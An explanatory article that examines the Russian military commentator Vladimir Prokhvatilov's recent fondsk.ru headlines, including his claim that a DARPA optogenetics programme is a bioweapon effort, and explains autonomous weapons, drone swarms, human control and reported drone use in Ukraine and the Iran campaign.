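# Vladimir Prokhvatilov on autonomous weapons and drone swarms

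## Who Vladimir Prokhvatilov is and what he has published

Vladimir Prokhvatilov is a Russian commentator on military affairs. He writes for fondsk.ru, the Russian-language website of the Strategic Culture Foundation, which publishes articles on world politics and war. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, but his column in the early summer of 2026 was about subjects other than drones or autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action).

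Vladimir Prokhvatilov's author page at the Strategic Culture Foundation, *Владимир Прохватилов*, has a photograph, the label "Военный эксперт" (military expert) and a list of articles. It gives no rank, service record, degree or institution, so a reader cannot tell from it where his expertise comes from. His subjects include battleships and a research programme in optogenetics, the control of living cells with light. A military background would help him write about battleships, but it would not by itself equip him to judge the optogenetics research.

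### The outlet

Fondsk.ru mixes news, opinion and history. Its recurring themes include the conflict in Ukraine, the crisis in Europe, colonialism, Orthodoxy, and defence and security. It also runs regular bulletins from the front, such as the foundation's *Специальная военная операция ВС РФ и события на Украине 13 октября, вечер* (2026), which covers Russian advances in the Donbas, the "liberation" of Annopolye and strikes on Ukrainian military sites in Kyiv. The site uses the Russian government's name for the war, "special military operation", as a plain description.

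The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the foundation in April 2021. It alleged that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, directs the foundation's online journal, and that the journal gives conspiracy theorists a platform while hiding its Russian origins. The allegation of hidden origins fits the foundation's English-language publishing better than it fits fondsk.ru, which is in Russian and open about its origins. The allegation that the SVR directs the journal matters more to a reader of Prokhvatilov. If it is true, he writes for an outlet with a state purpose, and his choice of subjects may reflect that purpose as well as his own interests. It would not show that any particular article is wrong, so each article would still need to be checked.

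### The articles

On 9 June 2026 the six newest entries on his author page were these, with the headlines shortened and in English:

- 9 June: a huge explosion at Cape Canaveral may have been sabotage by competitors.
- 4 June: Africans accuse the US military of "importing" the Ebola virus.
- 3 June: members of the US Congress want to block construction of the "Trump battleships".
- 1 June: the United States is using modern science to develop a new generation of biological weapons.
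- 31 May: after quarrelling with China, the United States is searching the world for tungsten in a panic.
- 29 May: US naval biolaboratories bring death from fever to the countries that host them.

He published these six articles in twelve days, a fast pace, but the period is too short to show whether he keeps it up. All six are about the United States and portray it as in trouble or doing wrong. Three concern disease or biological weapons. The two closest to conventional arms are the battleship article and the one on tungsten, which links the search for the metal to depleted stocks of precision weapons and air defences after a US campaign against Iran. The 1 June article concerns DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which also funds work on autonomy, but its subject is biology.

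The headlines differ in how firmly they state Prokhvatilov's claims. The one about Cape Canaveral is hedged with "may have been", and the one about Ebola repeats an accusation made by others. The headline on biological weapons states as fact that a US weapons effort exists. A reader who wants to hold Prokhvatilov to his claims would therefore do best to start with the unhedged ones, and with those that can be checked against a public record, such as a vote or an amendment in Congress.

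None of the six headlines mentions drones, swarms, combat robots or military AI. No article by him on those subjects has turned up elsewhere on fondsk.ru or in other Russian outlets, though he may have written one.

Fondsk.ru publishes articles on these subjects that could be mistaken for Prokhvatilov's. The foundation's *В Латвии действует команда специалистов ВСУ в области дронов* (2026) is about a team of Ukrainian military drone specialists in Latvia, and presents an agreement between the two countries as legal cover for a Ukrainian military presence there. *Дамоклов меч ИИ над человечеством. Он пострашнее ядерного оружия* (2026), whose title compares AI to a sword of Damocles more frightening than nuclear weapons, is about what could happen if an AI assistant wrongly reported an enemy nuclear launch to the people in charge of weapons of mass destruction. There is no basis for attributing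 either article to Prokhvatilov, so neither is evidence that he shares his outlet's opinions.

### What the terms mean

Much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about whether a person or a machine makes each decision. One demonstration makes most of the distinctions clear. The journalist Katrina Manson described it for Bloomberg in August 2026, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA retold her article at length in *Bloomberg: Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька* (2026).

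Auterion, a company that builds the "brains" of drones, hosted the demonstration on a farm in Maryland. The target was a working British tank from 1984 that the company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, had bought online for a little over $100,000. An operator launched five small quadcopters, which formed a V. On a handheld display, he zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone's camera and marked five different patches of pixels on the tank. Then he flipped up a red safety cover and pressed one button.

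From that moment the drones flew themselves. Each tracked its own patch of pixels and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They flew the last 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives.

A person decided to attack, chose this tank as the target, and set where and when each drone should hit it, while the software determined how the drones got there. This is **terminal guidance**, in which a drone steers itself over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. The software's task is fairly simple. It has to follow a patch of image as the view changes, but it doesn't have to recognize that the patch belongs to a tank, let alone whose tank it is, so the drones would presumably have hit a barn if the operator had marked five patches on one.

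**Target selection** is the decision about which object or person to attack. For the five drones to make that decision, their software would have to find and identify a tank by itself, which engineers call automatic target recognition, and someone would have to permit the drones to act on the result without human approval. The drones become an **autonomous weapon** only when both conditions are met.

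Meier told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion's technology had already carried out hundreds of strikes in Ukraine using automatic target recognition. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces said he was unable to comment. Meier also said that a human commander always checks a target found by the AI before letting the drone strike, although the technology can already run the whole sequence without a person. If he is right, only a rule that their users follow separates these drones from autonomous weapons. An outside observer would have trouble verifying that users follow it, since strikes with and without the check could look the same from the ground. Meier has a product to sell, which is a reason for some caution about his figures, but he has no obvious motive to exaggerate how easily a customer could drop the human check.

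He does not want to help decide whether customers should drop it. "This is a political decision," he said. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for international law to ban machines that can take human lives at their own discretion and without human control. His concern is lethal autonomy, the use of autonomous weapons against people. The farm demonstration falls outside such a ban because a person chose the target and the attack was mock. The ban would clearly apply if the tank had a crew and no operator chose the target.

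**Human control** is a person's ability to approve, supervise or stop an attack. A commander who must approve an attack has much more control than one who can only stop it, because an attack that doesn't need approval goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. At 20 metres a second, a plausible speed for a small quadcopter, a drone covers 200 metres in ten seconds. A person watching five drones at once would have to notice a mistake, understand it and react within that time.

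The Pentagon selected Auterion and 26 other companies for Swarm Forge, a competition to develop autonomous drone swarms. A defence official told Bloomberg that people in these trials are "over the loop", which is neither quite "in the loop" nor out of it. The drones can detect and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice.

That confirmation mattered in a June 2026 trial in which drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some of the drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups outside the designated area of operations, and commanders rejected those targets. The official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert. The official did not name the companies, and an error rate cannot be calculated from one incident. But this kind of mistake can occur only when software proposes targets,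 because with terminal guidance alone a person has already picked the vehicle.

### Swarms and jamming

A **drone swarm** is a group of drones that coordinate with one another rather than being flown separately. *Рої дронів — кульмінація дронізації воєн* (2024), an article in the journal of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, treats swarming as the culmination of a progression from single drones to group and mass use. In its account, a swarm can include ground, surface and underwater vehicles as well as aircraft. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025) defines a swarm somewhat more strictly, as weapons that communicate in real time and make semi-autonomous or fully autonomous decisions. According to that article, some military theorists speculate that swarms would eliminate tactics that depend on orders from above.

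Swarming and autonomous target selection are separate capabilities, though writers often conflate them. The five drones in Maryland flew as a group against a target that a person chose. A single drone that picks its own target would be an autonomous weapon but not a swarm. According to Bloomberg, Auterion's drones in Ukraine operate autonomously but one at a time. The company carried out its first live swarm strike in the United States in early 2026, when its drones destroyed three inflatable tanks at a National Guard base in Florida, though these targets could not fire back. Someone at a rival company said that radio links can be difficult to get right, and the defence official said that it can be difficult to fit enough computing power for AI on a combat drone.

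An enemy can also attack radio links. For drones, **electronic warfare** means jamming or faking the radio and navigation signals they depend on. If jamming cuts the link a few hundred metres from the target, a drone with terminal guidance can still finish the flight, but one that needs its pilot's signal all the way is lost. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as competing to field AI drones, which could need fewer operators and withstand jamming better.

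Jamming also cuts the channel through which a commander would approve a target or call off an attack. An army that wants its drones to work under heavy jamming can have a person choose the target before the link is lost, as the operator in Maryland did, or let the software choose afterwards. The first option works only for a tank that is already on the screen.

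## His account of Western weapons programmes, checked against documents

Prokhvatilov has no known article on Western drones, swarms or military AI, so there are no claims of his to check. He could draw on Russian news coverage, which a hostile writer could use to portray the United States as dangerous or as behind on drones. On 26 November 2026 the news site Vesti.ru summarized a report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, on ten military and intelligence AI projects. The US Army plans to fit its future XM30 infantry fighting vehicle with AI sensors that find and track enemy drones, the Navy is putting automatic target recognition on uncrewed vessels, and Special Operations Command is building a system called CHAOS so that air and sea drones can work together autonomously. Earlier that month another site, Life.ru, relayed a Wall Street Journal interview with Emil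 Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who said that the mass use of drones by Russia and Ukraine had caught the United States off guard.

Prokhvatilov's article of 1 June 2026, which is about biology, is the closest he comes to military research. It is a useful example of how he treats an American source, but it doesn't show what he thinks about autonomous weapons.

### From a DARPA programme to a weapon

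In the summary on his author page, Prokhvatilov cites DARPA's generative optogenetics programme as his evidence for a new generation of US biological weapons. He says the programme "means" that the Pentagon is giving up some expensive kind of engineering. The programme exists, and DARPA has published a good deal about it, so readers can compare his claim with the agency's account.

The programme is about making DNA and RNA, the molecules that carry genetic instructions. Laboratories usually make them to order chemically, adding one base (one "letter") at a time. According to DARPA's December 2025 call for proposals, *Generative Optogenetics (GO)*, each base takes 20 to 45 minutes to add, about one in a hundred is wrong, and DNA made this way can't be longer than about 200 base pairs. To get a whole gene, a laboratory has to join shorter pieces, which takes from ten days to over a month, and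 then get the gene into a cell.

DARPA is asking teams to design a "nucleic acid compiler", a group of proteins that would build DNA or RNA inside a living cell in response to different colours of light. Roughly, each of four colours would make the compiler add one of the four bases, so a series of flashes would produce a strand that the cell could use as it uses its own genes. The target is a strand of 3,000 bases built at one base per second, which would take 50 minutes.

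This is a long way off. Existing systems can tell three colours apart in a cell, but the compiler needs four. DARPA (2026) told applicants to plan for a start on 1 April 2026. On that timetable, teams would have to show four working light sensors by about the end of 2026 and a complete compiler in a living cell by the autumn of 2028. When Prokhvatilov's article came out, the teams would have been two months into work on the parts, with first-phase awards of less than $2 million each.

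DARPA says the programme is meant to serve medicine, agriculture and manufacturing, though it also calls synthetic DNA and RNA crucial for national security. These stated aims are weak evidence, because an agency hiding a weapon would probably state the same ones. DARPA's rules for the teams are better evidence. They bar research on people or animals and the use of any gene that is export-controlled or restricted for biosafety reasons. Such restrictions would be odd for a weapons project, since they presumably cover the genes behind dangerous germs and toxins. The first phase is unclassified and open to foreigners who meet the security and export rules.

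The headline also conflicts with the physics, at least if the light is supposed to be the weapon. Light can write DNA only in a cell that already contains the compiler, so shining it at an ordinary person would write nothing. An attacker would first have to get the compiler into the victim's cells by physically delivering genes, the step DARPA is trying to make unnecessary. The attacker would then have to send the right flashes through the body to those cells. DARPA has asked for neither capability and has ruled out developing new optical systems.

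Misuse in production is easier to imagine. A team in the programme at the University of California, Santa Barbara, is engineering yeast to make light-responsive enzymes. According to the university, DARPA ultimately wants to email instructions to a remote place, such as a military base or a space station, and have proteins made there. Someone with such yeast might be able to make a harmful protein without ordering DNA from a supplier who could ask questions.

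DARPA evidently sees some risk. It will restrict information from the second phase because a working compiler would perform much like DNA synthesizers already under export control. It also forbids teams to publish the compiler's genetic sequence. When an applicant asked how the technology would change biosecurity risks, DARPA called it "an excellent question" and said a working group would explore it. DARPA's *Generative Optogenetics (GO) workshop* in October 2026 also included biosecurity among its topics.

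An article could fairly have pressed DARPA on the dangers, because the agency was funding the technology before it had a public answer about them. But Prokhvatilov's headline is about what the United States is doing, and DARPA's documents describe no project to make a weapon. When he writes "means" in his summary, he treats a call for research proposals as a Pentagon decision about how it will make things from now on. DARPA describes the programme as "solely focused on building a proof-of-concept".

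Prokhvatilov's named evidence for a biological weapon is a public programme. If the weapon is secret, he needs other evidence, and the historical record doesn't supply any. According to *United States Biological Overview*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, President Nixon abolished the country's offensive programme in 1969 and the United States has not had one since. Nobody announces a biological weapons programme, so its absence from public documents proves little, and NTI can't rule out one that nobody has found. But Prokhvatilov claims that a programme exists, so it is up to him to provide the evidence.

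Russian officials already take the programme's existence for granted. The first chapter of a Russian Parliamentary Commission (2023) report on US biological laboratories in Ukraine is called "Creating Global Biological Threats by the United States". It has sections on an American biological weapons programme and on changing tactics in dual-use research (research with both civilian and military uses). A reader who accepts that chapter will see any new DARPA project in biology as the next part of the programme. If the reader then treats the project as proof that the programme exists, the reasoning is circular. Prokhvatilov's headline fits the commission's position, but that doesn't show he took his argument from it.

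Scientists have made a more careful case against DARPA. Dobrovidova (2018), in *A genie in a bottle*, described a dispute over Insect Allies, a $27 million programme to change the genes of crops in the field using viruses carried by insects. German and French scientists argued in the journal *Science* that the work could be used to develop a new type of biological weapon. Their claim was about what the research makes possible, and they could point to a specific feature of it, the release of these viruses by insects in open fields.

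The closest thing to such a feature in the optogenetics programme is the phrase "remote, scalable dissemination of genetic instructions" in the call for proposals. DARPA also writes there about reducing dependence on supply lines during long operations such as human spaceflight. The phrase sounds sinister on its own, but it could also describe sending instructions electronically to yeast in a vat.

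### Tungsten, battleships and hedged accusations

Prokhvatilov's articles on conventional arms start from more ordinary claims. In his article of 31 May 2026, he links the US search for tungsten, after the quarrel with China, to weapons stocks that he says the campaign against Iran has critically depleted. Tungsten is a dense, hard metal used in armour-piercing ammunition and many other products.

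These are separate problems, since a war uses up weapons and a quarrel with a supplier makes them harder to replace. The part about China has a basis, as China mines most of the world's tungsten and in February 2025 began requiring licences to export some tungsten products. It is harder to establish how far the campaign ran down the stocks, because the Pentagon doesn't publish full missile inventories. The "panic" in the headline is Prokhvatilov's interpretation. Any government would look for other suppliers if its main one restricted sales, and that search could also be described as planning.

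His battleship article of 3 June has a headline about blocking construction, but according to its summary, lawmakers intend only to delay the start of work on the first ship, which would be nuclear-powered, until some condition is met. Congress often withholds money for a weapon until the Pentagon provides a report or a cost estimate, and a proposal by some members has no effect until it becomes law. The dispute may mean that the ship is a bad idea, but it also means that someone is asking questions about it before the Navy starts building.

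Prokhvatilov sometimes hedges his more serious accusations in the headline and states them more bluntly in the text. In the text of his article on the Cape Canaveral explosion, he presents sabotage as one of "the realities of modern America", where, he says, the largest private companies compete by any means. Even if that were true of American business in general, it would not be evidence about this explosion. In the text of his Ebola article, he says in his own voice that the Pentagon has set up a network of field biolaboratories in Africa, and gives Ghana and Djibouti as examples. As with DARPA, confirming the part that is easy to check would not confirm the accusation. A reader could confirm that a laboratory exists and still not know where an outbreak came from.

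He presents the United States as dangerous in some fields and failing in others. In his three articles on disease and biological weapons, it is a threat to other countries. In the ones on tungsten and battleships, it is short of weapons or divided over which to build, and he suggests that its companies may be sabotaging one another at Cape Canaveral. These portrayals are compatible, since a country can run out of missiles and still have excellent laboratories. But they make his overall picture hard to disprove, because American success can count as a threat and American failure as decline.

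Six articles are too few to show that he always divides things this way. The division also doesn't help predict what he would write about American drones, which are both a subject of advanced research and a product that factories must make in large numbers.

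## Drones, swarms and target selection in recent wars

The US campaign against Iran is the only recent war Prokhvatilov is known to have discussed. His only known comment on it is a remark in his tungsten article that American precision weapons and air defences had already been depleted.

Fondsk.ru published an article on Ukrainian drones on 29 October 2026, but Taya Silvergelm wrote it, not Prokhvatilov. Her article, *Две реальности Вашингтона*, is about a dispute in Washington over Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite network, after connections at the Ukrainian front slowed sharply in mid-October. In her account, a group of senators wants Ukraine to have the digital means to strike deep inside Russia, while the White House and SpaceX fear nuclear escalation. That fear is about how far Ukraine can strike with American help, so the article says little about autonomous weapons.

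Prokhvatilov is not known to have said that machines that select targets, whether Western or Russian, offer any military advantage or pose any risk. Evidence from recent wars is still useful for judging anything he may publish on the subject, because commentators can easily mistake cheap or numerous drones for autonomous ones.

### Cheap drones in the Iran campaign

Neuman and Lonsdorf (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR, in *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare*, that such drones were catching the United States off guard. Their article opens in a residential neighbourhood of Erbil, in Iraqi Kurdistan, as drones come in overhead.

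Such attacks make Prokhvatilov's claim about air defences more plausible. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also uses, is usually estimated to cost tens of thousands of dollars, while an interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs several million. A defender who keeps firing Patriot missiles at Shaheds will run short of missiles even if every shot hits. Prokhvatilov isn't known to have made this argument.

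A basic Shahed drone flies to coordinates that a person loads before launch, so it does not choose its own target. A hundred of them launched together can overwhelm a city's defences even if they do not communicate with one another, which they would have to do to count as a swarm.

Newer versions are harder to classify. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense, a Shahed factory that Ukraine attacked at Alabuga, in Russia, had parts for 400 drones, including thermal cameras. The article describes machine vision as a step towards both autonomous navigation and automatic target recognition, which are quite different uses of a camera. A drone can compare the ground below with a stored map to find its way when jamming blocks satellite navigation, and it can home in on a building that a person picked before launch. The drone doesn't select its own target in either case, but a camera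 found in the wreckage would also be consistent with target selection.

### What changed in Ukraine

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that AI had not yet revolutionized the battlefield. Russia and Ukraine were competing to automate targeting, battlefield analysis and coordination between drones. Only automated targeting could involve letting a machine decide whom to attack.

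*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, gives a similar picture of the Ukrainian side. Fully autonomous warfare was still an aspiration. Partial autonomy had advanced a good deal, especially in the air, but human oversight remained critical in decisions to attack. The paper opens by quoting a Russian soldier who saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. His account is good evidence that there were many drones, but not that they were autonomous, because a drone with a pilot several kilometres away would have looked the same to him.

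The Insider's *General AI* reports that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argues that the war has produced one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. Schmidt has a commercial interest in the claim because he founded Perennial Autonomy, a company that is helping to bring AI to the Ukrainian front. But he and the Institute for the Study of War could both be right, since drones can transform a war while people still choose nearly all the targets.

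Small swarms had also reached the front. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, Ukraine uses groups of armed drones running software from Swarmer, an American start-up, against Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. The drones decide among themselves which of them attacks first and when. This goes further than Auterion's tank demonstration in Maryland, where the operator assigned each drone its point of impact, but choosing the order and timing of an attack is different from choosing its target. If a person selects a trench and the drones decide which one attacks first, the person has made the decision that matters most to the people in the trench.

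The stronger evidence of target selection concerns Russia, particularly its V2U strike drone. *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, says that Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U on the Pokrovsk front in October 2025. According to the article, the drone can find and select targets independently, even in adverse conditions, and coordinate with dozens of other drones. If so, it is both an autonomous weapon and part of a swarm.

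Frontliner draws partly on another CSIS paper, Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), so it is not fully independent of CSIS. According to Frontliner's summary, Russia combines decentralized innovation and commercial technology with state coordination, and the V2U is at the core of this system. This would help explain how Russia could move quickly despite sanctions, since commercial cameras and processors are much easier to get than military ones.

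Forces that can coordinate dozens of drones may not regularly send dozens out together. Examining a captured drone may not show whether its users let it attack without a person's approval. The strongest evidence of that would be a drone that can search for targets but has no working link to an operator, because nobody could then have approved the target.

Frontliner also says that the Geran-4, a Russian drone unveiled in 2026, detects and strikes targets on its own. That description doesn't make clear whether the drone looks for a particular object that a person has specified, which would be an advanced form of terminal guidance, or for anything of a certain type, which would be target selection.

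In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks in drones. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that he named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya as autonomous drones Russia already has. He also said that Russian systems can recognize a soldier by the presence of a weapon, and that Ukraine was not yet using this technology on a large scale.

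Beskrestnov's statement is better evidence than the praise from RT's own experts, who called Russia's results outstanding and expected AI drones to become routine in its army soon. RT had an obvious reason to publicize the statement, but Beskrestnov had little reason to flatter Russia. His statement is not decisive, since an adviser who wants more money for Ukrainian AI might stress how far behind his country is.

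His statement probably doesn't conflict with Auterion's claim that its drones had carried out hundreds of strikes in Ukraine using automatic target recognition. Ukraine uses drones by the million, so a few hundred strikes would be a tiny share. Software that recognizes vehicles is also different from software that recognizes armed people.

Recognizing people by their weapons brings the technology close to lethal autonomy. Software can learn to recognize a rifle, but a rifle doesn't show which side its owner is on, and a hunter or a police officer may carry one too. The laws of war protect a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight, even if a rifle is lying beside him. A person checking the picture might notice that he is wounded, but nobody can check it if jamming has cut the link.

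By autumn 2026, both Ukrainian and Russian accounts described Russia as fielding drones that could choose their own targets, so the Institute for the Study of War's finding was out of date in that respect. It is much less clear how many of these drones there were and how often they attacked without a person's approval.

### Other Russian voices and the UN draft

Prokhvatilov is one of many Russians who comment on weapons for a general audience. Igor Korotchenko edits the magazine *National Defence*, and Yuri Knutov is a historian of air defence. The Russian media often quote both on military matters. Vadim Kozyulin has worked more directly on autonomous weapons, as a problem of arms control.

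Prokhvatilov has no known comment on regulation, although Russia is an important party to the dispute. In September 2026 the Washington Post reported that Russia and the United States had removed provisions on human control from a draft UN text. This is presumably the draft that governments have been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Those talks work by consensus, so a government can in effect remove a passage by refusing to accept any text that contains it.

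The report fits how the two countries have voted. Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, while the United States supported them, and in 2025 both voted against. But these votes don't establish who removed which words from a separate draft. That would require comparing successive versions of the draft with what each delegation asked for.

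The dispute would be awkward for a columnist who usually portrays the United States as a danger to others. If he condemned the United States for resisting rules on human control, he would also have to explain why Russia was resisting them.
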